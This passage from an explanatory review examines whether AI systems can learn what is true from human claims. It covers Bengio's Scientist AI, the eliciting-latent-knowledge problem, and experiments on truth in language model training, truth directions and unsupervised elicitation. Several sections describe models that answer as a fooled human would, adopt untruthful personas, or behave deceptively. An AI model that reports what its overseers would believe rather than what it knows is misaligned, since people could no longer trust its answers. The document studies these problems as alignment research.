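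The accuracy of the average depends on the suggestions, and Requirement 4.6 guarantees only one of them. Suppose ten witnesses say the boiler was safe, and they are equally likely to be all neutral or to all have a stake. If the Explainer proposes the shared stake, their testimony multiplies the odds that the boiler was safe by about 12. If it doesn't, and the Predictor treats the witnesses as unconnected, each statement multiplies the odds by 2.1, and all ten multiply them by about 1,700. No rule requires the Explainer to propose the stake, because none of the witnesses mentioned it.

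The paper requires the training objective to be a function J that is zero when all the Predictor's answers equal the Bayesian posterior and positive otherwise, but it gives no formula for J. Such a function has to penalise inconsistency, among other things. If the Predictor directly gives the boiler a 40% chance of having been safe while its own table implies 68%, at least one of its numbers must be wrong.

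### What a single claim can teach

A simpler model, which is an illustration and not the paper's objective, shows what kind of signal a claim provides. Let π be the probability that x is true, a the chance that somebody makes the claim if x is true, and b the chance that they make it if x is false. Then

P(claim) = πa + (1 − π)b

Suppose that training raises the logarithm of this probability whenever the claim appears. The slope of the logarithm in π is

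(a − b) / P(claim)

A claim with a positive slope pushes π up. If π is 0.5, the neutral engineer's "safe" (a = 0.9, b = 0.1) has a slope of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The factory owner's "safe" (a = 0.99, b = 0.8) has a slope of only 0.21. If somebody would make the claim just as often whether or not it was true, a equals b and the slope is zero, so the model can learn something from the claim about how people talk but nothing about x.

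Networks usually compute a probability from its log-odds, ln(π/(1 − π)). Measured in log-odds, the slope becomes

π(1 − π)(a − b) / P(claim) = πa / P(claim) − π

By Bayes' rule, πa / P(claim) is the probability of x given the claim. The training signal is therefore this probability minus the probability the model assigned to x before the claim. For the engineer this is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and for the owner it is 0.05.

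Repeating this step on the engineer's one statement would push π to 1, whereas Bayes' rule gives 0.9. A system trained only to make the recorded claims as probable as possible would therefore become overconfident. This is one reason to aim for the posterior, which includes a prior and uses each record only once.

The model also has to learn a and b. It can make a claim more probable by raising π or by raising b, which amounts to concluding that people say such things anyway. When π is 0.5, the same small increase in a or b raises the claim's probability equally, so the claim alone gives no reason to attribute it to honest reporting rather than idle talk.

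### Which state means "true"?

Learning all three numbers from claims leads to a worse problem. Imagine a newspaper that reported the arrival of a ship on 500 of 1,000 days. For each day, x is the statement "A ship came", and π is now the share of days on which one did. Two quite different accounts of the newspaper fit its record equally well:

| | π | a | b | P(report) | Probability that a ship came, given a report |
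|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 90% |
| Mostly wrong | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 10% |

Many other combinations would produce 500 reports, such as 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, because one frequency can't determine three numbers. Adding more newspapers with independent errors can rule out most of these combinations. But for any solution, replacing π with 1 − π and swapping a and b for every newspaper gives a second solution that fits equally well, as with Ada, Ben and Cal. A system that has to recognise popular misconceptions can't rule out the second solution by assuming that people do better than chance.

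The swap matters in the Scientist AI because the latent variable is named "A ship came", and somebody will ask about it and rely on the answer. A network that had learned the reversed version would predict the newspaper's reports perfectly but give the wrong answer about the ships. If the variable had no name, the swap would only exchange two labels and do no harm.

A little direct evidence solves the problem. Suppose the newspaper is mostly right, and the port's own log shows which of ten days had ships. Comparing the log with the reports will typically favour the correct version by about 10,000 to 1. It is harder to give factual sentences the right meaning on subjects where there is no direct evidence.

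### Why the authors expect the right meaning

Bengio and colleagues offer several arguments, which they describe as premises that need testing, not proven results. One premise, Assumption 4.10 (*factual latent dominance*), is that with enough data, the best explanations will typically give a central role to facts about the world, although people's statements may also appear among the causes. They reason that the state of the world usually causes beliefs, and beliefs cause statements.

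A single fact can also explain many statements. Suppose 100 laboratories all report that a compound has some property. A model that treats each report as a separate coin toss needs 100 bits to record them. A model in which the property causes all the reports needs about one bit, plus a description of how the property leads to reports. The intended prior favours causal models with short descriptions, so it should favour the common cause. Facts also constrain each other in a way that statements do not, because two people can make contradictory claims but the claims can't both be true.

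Assumption 4.11 is that the trained Predictor will understand the statements people ask about. Language is *compositional*, meaning that we can work out what a new sentence means from its parts and how they fit together. A network that has learned "ship", "came" and "yesterday" from other sentences can interpret a sentence that combines them for the first time. Existing language models do this well, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that skill with language does not guarantee that a variable written as a fact will mean what we intend.

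Remark 4.7 therefore adds an argument about *semantic anchoring*. The network uses the same words to name a fact and to record the content of a claim about it, and those words appear in many contexts. The fact has to fit paraphrases, translations, consequences, contradictions, measurements and statements by many authors. A variable with a different, hidden meaning should fit this evidence less well and need a longer description.

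Logical consequences do in fact rule out the simple reversal. Suppose that ships came on 75 days out of 100, and that on 30 of those days a ship carried tea. If the network had reversed every variable, "A ship came" would be true on 25 days and "A ship carrying tea came" on 70. But a ship carrying tea is a ship, so ships carrying tea can't come on more days than ships do. A Predictor that respects this rule has to give up the reversed version. (Negation alone would not be enough, since reversing both "A ship came" and "No ship came" leaves them opposites.)

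### When everyone agrees, or nobody can measure

These arguments are weaker when informed people share a mistake. From the 1920s until 1956, biologists believed that human cells contain 48 chromosomes, but the correct number is 46. If the Scientist AI were trained on text that ends in 1955, what biologists wrote in that text about the number would generally be wrong.

"Human cells contain 48 chromosomes" would compactly explain thousands of statements in textbooks and articles, but so would "An early researcher miscounted, and later authors trusted the count." Each explanation gives a central role to a fact about the world, so Assumption 4.10 could hold whichever one was selected. The compression argument favours a common cause, but it gives little help in choosing between these two.

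Assumption 4.11 could hold too, because "48 chromosomes" is easy to understand. The network might interpret the sentence correctly and still give it a high probability. Semantic anchoring would not help much either, since textbooks in every language agreed on the count and on what followed from it, that a sperm cell should have 24. In 1956, Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan published a better count, made from clearer preparations of the cells. Until then, a careful system should have kept some doubt about the older counts, but it could not have got the right number from the textbooks alone.

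A network trained on today's text can easily avoid this particular error, because the dataset contains both the mistake and its correction. It also contains an explanation of how the mistake arose, which could help the network recognise similar cases. The network could still go wrong by learning mistakes that nobody has corrected yet, or in subjects where nobody can take a measurement.

Private feelings have no record equivalent to the port's log. Suppose that 95% of people who enjoyed writing their dissertation say so, and that 90% of those who did not enjoy it say the same out of politeness. With π at 0.5, the slope is only 0.05. The network would also have to learn the 90% figure, which requires knowing who was being polite. Late nights in the library or a quick change of career provide some evidence, but we know what such behaviour suggests about enjoyment largely because people have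 told us about their feelings.

Shared errors and missing measurements also allow a subtler mistake than reversal. A variable named "x is true" could come to mean "informed people accept x". This meaning would stay consistent under paraphrase and translation, and it would mostly respect logical consequences, because informed people who accept a claim usually accept what obviously follows from it. Bengio and colleagues argue that a hidden meaning would require a longer description. That seems right for a bizarre meaning, but most of the dataset consists of claims, and "informed people accept x" may be a simpler way to predict them than the truth plus an account of how people make mistakes.

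The most useful training examples are therefore measurements that contradicted what nearly everybody said, such as the 1956 count. A careless choice of verified facts could leave them out. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Wiblin suggested building a rough first version with a conservative set of facts that 99.9% of people would agree with, and Bengio replied that a quick prototype along these lines was the plan. Such a set would be easy to assemble and would contain few errors, but almost everything in it would be both true and generally accepted, so it could not teach the network the difference between the two.

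### Eliciting latent knowledge

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a general form of this problem, which they called *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), in a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group. They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the AI may have worked out that the diamond is gone, because that helps it predict the video. A person who sees only the video will think the diamond is still there.

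Suppose people train the AI to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" It could learn to report what its own model of the vault implies, or to predict what a person watching the video would believe and report that instead. The two methods agree whenever the person is right, so training on those examples can't favour the truthful one. When the person has been fooled, the methods disagree, but the person supplies the wrong answer and training rewards the AI for giving the same one.

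The two ways of answering correspond to "x is true" and "informed people accept x". Bengio agreed with Wiblin that today's language models probably represent truth internally, because knowing the facts helps them predict text. If so, much of the difficulty is in getting a model to answer from this knowledge instead of answering as a person would have.

Bengio and colleagues think their design removes part of the problem. In the usual form of ELK, the knowledge is in unnamed variables, and researchers don't know where in the network to find them. The Scientist AI names its latent variables in ordinary language, so users can ask about them directly. The Explainer must also spell out the statements it relies on, and the Predictor's probabilities for them feed into the final answer. If an explanation sounded plausible but did not support the conclusion, the probabilities would be inconsistent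 and J would penalise them.

The names help only if the network uses them as we do. Asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio said that the meaning of the latent variables might drift. He had arguments against this but could not completely rule it out. He suggested checking whether the variables meant what a normal language model would take them to mean. This check should catch a strange meaning, but it might miss a variable that means "informed people accept x" instead of "x is true", since a normal language model also learned language from what people say.

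The 2026 paper also proposes testing the network on pairs of sentences, one stating a claim as fact and the other reporting that someone said it, such as "The Earth is flat" and "A member of the Flat Earth Society said that the Earth is flat". If the network gave similar probabilities to both sentences in many such pairs, it would have failed to separate facts from claims. Other proposed tests check whether its answers stay the same when a sentence is paraphrased or translated, and whether it handles contradictions and logical consequences correctly. To detect the subtler mistake, a tester would need pairs for which they know that informed opinion is wrong.

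Bengio and colleagues say they have not fully solved ELK. The network might have beliefs it can't express in sentences, or could make deductions that its answers don't reveal. In his talk, Bengio described the remaining risk as one-sided. With enough data and computation, people could trust a confident "true" or "false", but the system might still say "unknown" about something it could work out.

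The paper defines this kind of caution by comparing the Predictor with the posterior. At a tolerance of 0.1, the Predictor fails on a question if it gives a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. The paper proves that such failures become vanishingly rare as training continues, but the proof is only a few lines long because it assumes that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on the questions people ask.

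The paper's definition of honesty also compares answers with the posterior, not with the facts. If the text and the prior in 1955 supported 48 human chromosomes with 99% probability, a Predictor that gave 99% would count as honest, because the definition allows for honest mistakes. But a user who took that confident answer as knowledge would be wrong, since humans have 46. Confident answers about what people want or why they acted carry the same risk, but better instruments may never correct those mistakes.

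### Criticism and the first experiments

Critics of the proposal object that correlation between two things doesn't show which caused the other. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a discussion on LessWrong, includes the objection that nobody can deduce the correct causal model without making causal assumptions or taking actions. A reply points out that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before their effects and that people are usually right when they say one thing caused another.

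The 2026 paper does build in the rule about time, by not allowing a cause in its causal models to have a later date than its effect. It also acknowledges that some causal models will remain impossible to tell apart. In its example, one model has an object's mass in kilograms determine its mass in pounds, and another has the reverse. Confusing these would do no harm, but similar confusions about testimony can be more serious. A newspaper report that a bank is in trouble might result from the trouble, or might cause it by leading customers to withdraw their money. If the records give only the month, their dates won't show which came first.

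It is reasonable to assume that people are usually right about everyday causes, such as why a window broke, but the assumption fails when people share an error. Europeans blamed malaria on bad air for centuries, and its name comes from the Italian for "bad air". A system guided by how people ordinarily talk about causes would have learned the same mistake.

Someone in the same discussion complained that a system without active experience of the world would be a "knowledge indexing AI" and not a scientist. Bengio's comments to 80,000 Hours partly address this. The system could learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next, without carrying out the experiments itself. This should work well for learning chemistry or how to use a website. But the records of a revolution describe only one sequence of events, and nobody can rerun it with a different government to find out what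 caused it.

The published work so far is mostly theory. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that they were testing the project's components step by step. The July paper by Bengio and colleagues reports no experiments and lists tests of its assumptions about language as future work. It cites a 2022 paper by Tristan Deleu and colleagues, on learning the structure of causal models, as an early implementation of part of the approach.

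Bengio said his team could test the full idea by training small models from scratch, with fewer than about ten billion adjustable weights, or by fine-tuning a strong existing model with the new objective. The mathematical guarantees apply only to training from scratch. At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and was negotiating with governments for more. Bengio expected to get hundreds of millions of dollars and thought that would be enough for a proof of concept.

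He hopes to show that deceptive behaviour declines without a loss of capability. That would be valuable, but a model can stop deceiving people and still draw the wrong conclusions from what they say. A more direct test would be to train two models on the same records, one with Requirement 4.6 and one without, and hide the port's log for half of the days. If the requirement works, the model trained with it should judge those days more accurately, especially when all the newspapers were wrong.

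## What language models learn from contradictory text

A model trained to predict the next word would copy the mix of answers in its text if it learned each question separately, so a false answer given in 70% of texts would get a probability of 70%. But a network uses the same weights for every question, and it may learn answers that follow a common rule more easily than answers that follow none. If true answers follow rules more often than false ones, ordinary training could favour true answers without anyone labelling them.

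Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this idea on mathematics, where a program can check every answer.

### The same problems, solved correctly and wrongly

Krestnikov's main dataset contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each appeared twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random, so a solution might turn 6x + 15 − 4x into 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the other, all wrong solutions to the same type of problem contained the same mistake, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c. Krestnikov trained models of four sizes from scratch on each version, four times per size.

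To measure what a model had learned, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the error-making program could have produced for a problem, and calculated

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong solutions]

A model that copies the frequencies in its text scores 50%, because each problem had one correct solution and one wrong one. The table also gives the usual score, which is the percentage of comparisons in which the model assigns a higher probability to the correct solution than to one particular wrong solution.

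| Parameters | Share, random errors | Usual pairwise score, random errors | Share, one consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

The largest of these models gave the correct solution nine percentage points more often than copying would. A second dataset, made by a different program, produced almost the same figure (59.4%). When the false solutions followed a consistent rule, the correct solution had no advantage at any model size. The shares were slightly below 50% largely because the false rule produced slightly shorter solutions, and models tend to give shorter text more probability. When the two solutions were equally long, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

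Small models waste probability on text that never occurred in training, so their low shares with random errors don't mean that they preferred errors. On related problems with no false answers, a model with 3.5 million parameters gave the correct answer only 64.1% of the probability, while one with 86 million gave it 99.7%. A small preference for the truth could therefore go unnoticed in the smallest models. On the second dataset, this preference already appeared at 12 million parameters.

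### Why the pairwise score exaggerates

Suppose a model gives the correct solution to a problem a probability of 50%. It can't predict which of ten possible errors a wrong solution will contain, so it divides the other 50% equally among them, giving each wrong solution 5%. The correct solution is then more probable than any single wrong one, and the model gets a perfect pairwise score even though it rates a solution as equally likely to be right or wrong.

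Krestnikov's problems had 12 possible wrong solutions on average. In the 86-million-parameter model, the correct solution had 77.6% of the probability when Krestnikov counted only the wrong solution from the training text, and 59.0% when the other wrong solutions were included. The pairwise score of 87.4% is 37 points above chance, about four times the correct solution's real advantage of 9 points over an even split.

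Vote splitting still matters to users because they normally see only the model's most probable answer. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models solve 500 test problems, those trained with random errors got 52.8% right and those trained with a consistent false rule got 35.5%. Scattered errors can therefore do less harm than shared ones, even if the model gives both kinds the same total probability.

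Scattered errors also did less harm when they were in the majority. With four random errors for every correct solution, copying would give the correct one 20%, but the model gave it 36.1%. A consistent false rule gained from every increase in its frequency. In the smallest model, on the second dataset, the false solution won 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and 90% when 80% did. (Here the pairwise score is fair, because there is only one wrong solution to compare.)

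### An explanation that failed its tests

The paper's title refers to a possible explanation, which is that next-word training is a kind of compression, since a model with a lower loss on a text could record that text in fewer bits. A model can cover all the correct solutions with one short rule, but it has to memorize random errors one by one. A consistent false rule is about as short as the true one, so compression favors neither. Bengio and colleagues make a similar argument for their Assumption 4.10, that facts about the world will be central to the best explanations.

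If this explanation is right, making the false system more complicated should make the model reject it more strongly. Krestnikov first tested this by using several false rules and picking one at random for each problem. Going from one rule to two raised the pairwise score from 47.0% to 79.1%, but only because the second rule split the false solutions' share of the probability between two answers. The correct solution's share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. An earlier version of the paper had treated the jump in the pairwise score as its main evidence.

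Another experiment used a single false rule and varied how many numbers a model had to store to apply it. The rule gave the product of a and b as a × b plus an entry from a fixed table, chosen by the value of a. As the table grew from 1 entry to 64, the 86-million-parameter model's share for the correct answer, counting all possible wrong answers, fell from 55.6% to 51.3%, whereas the explanation predicts a rise.

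Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the false system, and now presents compression as the motivation for the experiments, not as a mechanism they measured. The revised paper also drops the claims that models actively prefer consistent errors and that the effect appears at every size. In the table experiment, the correct answer still had an advantage with one entry, even though the false rule was then perfectly consistent. This rule corrupted only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct, which may be relevant, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation.

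### Errors that a model can predict

The most informative experiment varied how easily a model could predict which wrong answer it would see. Each problem kept the same set of about 17 or 18 possible wrong answers. In the easiest version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined the error. In harder versions, the error depended on the sum of two or three last digits. In the hardest, it depended on all the numbers together, and no model learned to use that rule. These models were larger, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters.

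| What determined the wrong answer | Share, 474 million parameters | Share, 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| All the numbers (never learned) | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| Three last digits | 48.8% | not tested |
| Two last digits | 49.2% | not tested |
| One last digit | 43.4% | 43.7% |

The correct answer had an advantage only when the model couldn't predict the error. Even so, at 474 million parameters, the correct answer still had about 65% of the probability when compared with only the wrong answer that the digit selected, so the result does not show that the models came to prefer predictable errors. The averages imply roughly 43% for the correct answer, 24% for the selected wrong answer and 32% for wrong answers that the digit had ruled out. The models had only partly learned the pattern, and they may just have been less sure of the arithmetic. Krestnikov saved only ratios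 of probabilities, which can't separate these two explanations, and the compared datasets did not contain the same problems.

This is one person's work, and nearly all of it concerns formal mathematics. The largest models are far smaller than commercial ones, and those above a billion parameters were trained on less than half of their text. Architecture may also matter, since a 413-million-parameter model with an older design gave the correct answer only 51.2% of the time when the errors were random.

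Krestnikov also tested ordinary prose by replacing names in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. When every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo", models preferred the true paragraph in 45.9% to 48.7% of comparisons, so again they did not filter out a consistent falsehood. When the replacements were random, the possible false paragraphs were far too numerous to calculate a fair score. The experiments therefore provide no clean evidence that models discount scattered errors in ordinary prose.

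### What is true and what sounds true

From text about the world, a model can also learn to recognise claims that sound plausible. Most plausible claims are true, so this works except on surprising truths and popular myths. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* tests whether models recognise truth or only plausibility. It gives them obvious examples, then asks about 287 surprising truths, such as that silver conducts electricity better than copper, and 277 common misconceptions.

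The researchers applied this test and several others to saved versions of two openly documented models, OLMo3 and Apertus, from different points in their training. They call the sudden switches between shallow patterns and real understanding *mode-hopping*. The clearest figures come from an arithmetic test in which the answers to a series of simple additions and subtractions are 1, 2, 3 and so on, until one breaks the sequence. OLMo3's 32-billion-parameter model scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable throughout.

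A model that recognises surprising truths at one point in training may judge by plausibility a little later, without any sign of the change in its usual scores. On the arithmetic test, averaging the weights of five saved versions reduced these swings but did not remove them. The researchers suspect that deep and shallow ways of answering compete for limited capacity in the network, and that recent training data determines which one the model uses. They were able to make a model steadier by choosing its training data, but they tried this only on the arithmetic test.

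### Grouping speakers by type

A model might also learn something about truth by learning which writers tend to be truthful. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that truthful writers share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model could then group these writers into a type, or *persona*, and expect them to be right on other subjects too. No writer would have to be right about everything, because the group would connect people who are reliable in different fields.

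Joshi and colleagues drew part of their evidence from Alpaca, a chatbot fine-tuned to follow instructions. A simple classifier could predict from Alpaca's activations whether it would answer a TruthfulQA question truthfully, before it began its answer. The prediction was better than chance but far from reliable, with an F1 score of about 65%. They then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on others that shared no facts with them. The share of truthful answers, as scored by an automatic judge, rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers reduced it to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia did not raise it.

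Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that some of this gain may come from habits that suit TruthfulQA, such as answering "no", which is often the right reply there. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered it to 31%, so the evidence that models can adopt an untruthful persona is stronger than the evidence for a truthful one.

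They also built an artificial world in which named agents wrote equations. Each operation had a true meaning and a false one, so one agent might write that 3 and 2 give 5, and another that they give 1. They trained a small model on these equations, then tested it on new agents whose answers it had seen for three operations but not for a fourth. When the training agents included a group who were nearly always right, the model predicted that a truthful new agent would be right about the fourth operation too. When each training agent was right about a different pair of operations, the model predicted that the most truthful new agent would be wrong about the fourth, because the training agent most like it was wrong there.

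When there was a truthful group, the model computed both answers before giving one. Classifiers could read the correct answer from its activations at least 91% of the time and the false answer at least 79%, whichever agent was speaking. Fine-tuning for truthfulness may therefore only need to change which answer the model gives. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* describes a less clear-cut case of a model with two answers available.

 

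*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on false claims, such as that the capital of Germany is Paris. Afterwards, the model gave only the correct answer for 12.2% of the facts it had known before training, only the false answer for 29.1%, both for 37.2%, and neither for the rest.

Later studies have tested parts of the persona hypothesis. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used random tags to show that a shared label can be enough for a model to learn more from one source than another. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* also tests whether models can connect scattered clues about a person. The researchers gave OLMo3 roughly 90 facts about Hitler, such as his dog's name, without naming him. From two trillion training tokens onward, the 32-billion-parameter model identified him about 90% of the time. But its accuracy on further questions, such as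 who his doctor was, swung between 20% and 95% from one saved version to the next. If models are as erratic with groups of truthful writers, recognising the type of writer won't always lead them to the right answer.

### Truth directions

If a model works out a true answer but doesn't always give it, researchers might do better to read the answer from its activations. The activations for each statement are a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Subtracting the average position of false statements from the average position of true ones gives a *truth direction*. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) reviews several studies in which simple classifiers of this kind reliably separated true statements from false ones. Negated statements, such as "Paris is not in Germany", were harder to classify until researchers used two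 dimensions instead of one.

Models do not always use the information they represent when they answer. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six open models before and after assistant training. Classifiers could detect the truth of negated statements almost perfectly in every model, but several models gave poor answers until they were trained as assistants. The same kind of training made answers worse on average when the models were asked whether a person or an AI had written a German text.

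The truth direction also changes with the surrounding text. Adarsh and colleagues measured it in four models, with and without a relevant passage before the statement. In the early layers, the directions with and without the passage were almost unrelated. They became more alike in the middle layers but never matched. Passages that contradicted what a model had learned in training changed the direction more than passages that agreed with it. A classifier built from statements without context might therefore work less well when the same statements appear in a misleading document.

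### Searching without labels

Finding a truth direction in this way requires statements that somebody has already marked true or false. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed *contrast-consistent search*, or CCS, which needs no such marks. It takes each question with the answer "yes" and again with the answer "no", and trains a classifier on the model's activations to give the two versions probabilities p₁ and p₂. Training minimizes

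(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second is small when one of them is close to 0, which stops the classifier from giving every answer a probability of 50%.

Truth satisfies both conditions, but so do many other things. Suppose a classifier gives "yes" a probability of 1 if the question mentions a city and 0 if it doesn't, and gives "no" the opposite. Its loss is exactly zero, although its output doesn't depend on which answer is right. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that arbitrary features can achieve zero loss in this way. In their experiments, methods of this kind found whatever feature was most prominent in the activations. When the text included a named character's opinion, for example, the classifier could learn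 to predict that opinion instead of the right answer. They expect later methods to have the same difficulty distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it simulates would know.

CCS also has the problem that the analyst had with Ada, Ben and Cal. Swapping true and false throughout leaves the loss unchanged, so someone has to decide which side is true.

### Labels that predict each other

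Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to rule out the irrelevant features. Their method, *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), looks for a set of labels that a pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another. The score for a set of labels is

U = α × ∑ log P(label of example i | example i and all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

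where α sets the balance between the two parts. Contradictions are simple, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as true. Without this penalty, the method can score well by giving every example the same label.

Suppose the examples are "honesty is more harmless than lying", "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", and the reverse of each. The rule against contradictions allows only one of each pair to be true. The model can most easily predict the remaining labeling that favours both honesty and correct code. The opposite labeling is just as consistent, but it conflicts with what the model has learned about the word "harmless". The pretrained model's grasp of language therefore helps determine which side is true, a question CCS leaves open.

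The program starts with about eight random labels and adds others one at a time, correcting earlier ones as it goes. Even when every starting label was wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the finished labels. The table shows the percentage of new examples that these models judged correctly.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on supplied labels |
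|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Guessing which blogger is male | not reported | 79.7% | 80.5% |

In the third row, the supplied labels are the opinions of single annotators, and ICM did better than they did. Five people asked to make the same judgement about the bloggers were right only 60% of the time. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to help train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet as an assistant. On average, this assistant matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

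"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" includes a task designed to be impossible for its method, ICM, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. The method can only bring out concepts that the model already has and connects with the question.

Others have questioned how much of the success depends on ICM itself. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested simpler methods on the same datasets to learn which parts matter. According to Anthropic, one simple method often produces labels of similar accuracy with much less computation. The model labels the data, its labels go into the prompt as examples, and the process repeats. A LessWrong commenter who was replicating *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* found that consistency mattered much more than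 mutual predictability, which Wen and colleagues credit most.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) raises the more serious concern that the usual datasets are too easy. It tested methods on datasets with a prominent feature unrelated to truth, an uneven mix of true and false claims, or questions with no factual answer. All the methods did worse when there was a prominent distracting feature, and some did worse with the uneven mix. The methods were often overconfident on questions about values. Combining several predictors helped with some distractions but didn't solve the problem.

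The high score on TruthfulQA needs careful interpretation. Its true answers differ from its false ones in wording, as Namjoo and colleagues showed, so coherent labels could partly reflect cautious phrasing. The misconceptions it covers are also well known, and the training text contains many corrections of them. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that methods such as ICM favour the labels that are simplest to describe given the pretrained model. That model has learned what people write, so if a popular error has never been corrected, the simplest labels may well include it.

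### Errors that hold together

In Krestnikov's mathematics, the rules of algebra determine the correct solution to a new problem. Social and historical text lacks this advantage because no rule determines, for example, the day a ship reached port. A model has to memorize the true date just as it would a misprint. If the mistakes are spread over many different dates, the true one may still be the model's most probable answer, but there is little reason to expect the extra nine points that Krestnikov's correct solutions gained.

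False beliefs about society are also often systematic. After the American Civil War, many former Confederates claimed that the South had fought for states' rights, not slavery. Memoirs, speeches and school textbooks repeated the claim and supported one another, and a reader could often predict it from the writer's side in the war. In Krestnikov's terms, the claim was both consistent and predictable. The models did not favor correct answers over errors of either kind, except in the unexplained case of the one-entry table.

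Historians can answer the claim with earlier documents, such as Mississippi's 1861 declaration of its reasons for seceding, which gave slavery as the main one. One of Krestnikov's side experiments suggests that such links between claims might help a model too. When the problems with a false rule also included checks from other areas of mathematics, the smallest model's pairwise score rose from 47.2% to 70.9%, and the 86-million-parameter model's from 51.4% to 60.5%. Krestnikov did not calculate the share for these models, so some of the gain may not be real.

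Knowing the type of speaker helps less when a whole profession is wrong. The biologists who wrote that humans have 48 chromosomes were formal, careful and in agreement, and a model would use those same features to recognise truthful writers. On a disputed war or election, the clearest division in the text may be between two parties, each with its own consistent account. A label-free method could then sort claims by party instead of by truth. Researchers can detect this in an experiment because they have the correct labels, but in real use the failure could go unnoticed.

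## Inferring what people want and think

Historians could check former Confederates' claims against a declaration from 1861, but nobody has such a document for what a living person wants. Researchers have to work from what the person says and chooses, and from what other people say or records show. Any of these sources can mislead. Suppose a smoker named Nora tells her doctor she wants to quit, perhaps only to avoid a lecture. She buys a packet of cigarettes every two days, which suggests she would rather smoke, but many people who badly want to quit do the same because nicotine is addictive. Her husband says she has never tried to quit, but he was away for the two weeks last spring when she did. Pharmacy records show she bought nicotine patches in March, but they were for her brother.

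Nora's remark and her husband's are communication acts. The shop's receipts are direct evidence that she bought cigarettes, but not that she wants to keep smoking. Her wish is a latent variable, which we have to infer whether we start from the remarks or the receipts.

### What choices reveal

Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, which people describe, from *revealed preferences*, which an analyst infers from choices. Machine learning researchers call this kind of inference *inverse reinforcement learning*. The analyst observes what someone does and looks for a *reward function* that would explain it. A reward function is a rule that gives each action a number for how much the person values it.

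People don't always pick what they value most, so the usual model assumes *noisy rationality*, meaning that they choose better options more often than worse ones. For a choice between a and b, the model is

P(a) = e^(βu(a)) / [e^(βu(a)) + e^(βu(b))]

where u(a) is the value of a to the person and β measures how consistently the person chooses the more valuable option. If β is 0, the choice is random, and if β is very large, the person almost always takes the better option. Rearranging gives

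β × [u(a) − u(b)] = ln[P(a) / P(b)]

Suppose a commuter takes the bus on 80 mornings out of 100 and the train on 20. The right side is then ln(80/20) = ln 4, or about 1.39. The record determines only the product on the left, which is the strength of the preference times the consistency of the person's choices, so a strong preference in an erratic person fits the record as well as a mild preference in a consistent one.

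*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, points out that the result also depends on what the analyst assumes about the commuter's options and information. If the railway was shut on 60 of those mornings, the commuter had a real choice on only 40 and took the bus on 20 of them. The right side is then ln 1 = 0, so there is no sign of a preference. An analyst who didn't know about the closure would wrongly conclude that the commuter preferred the bus.

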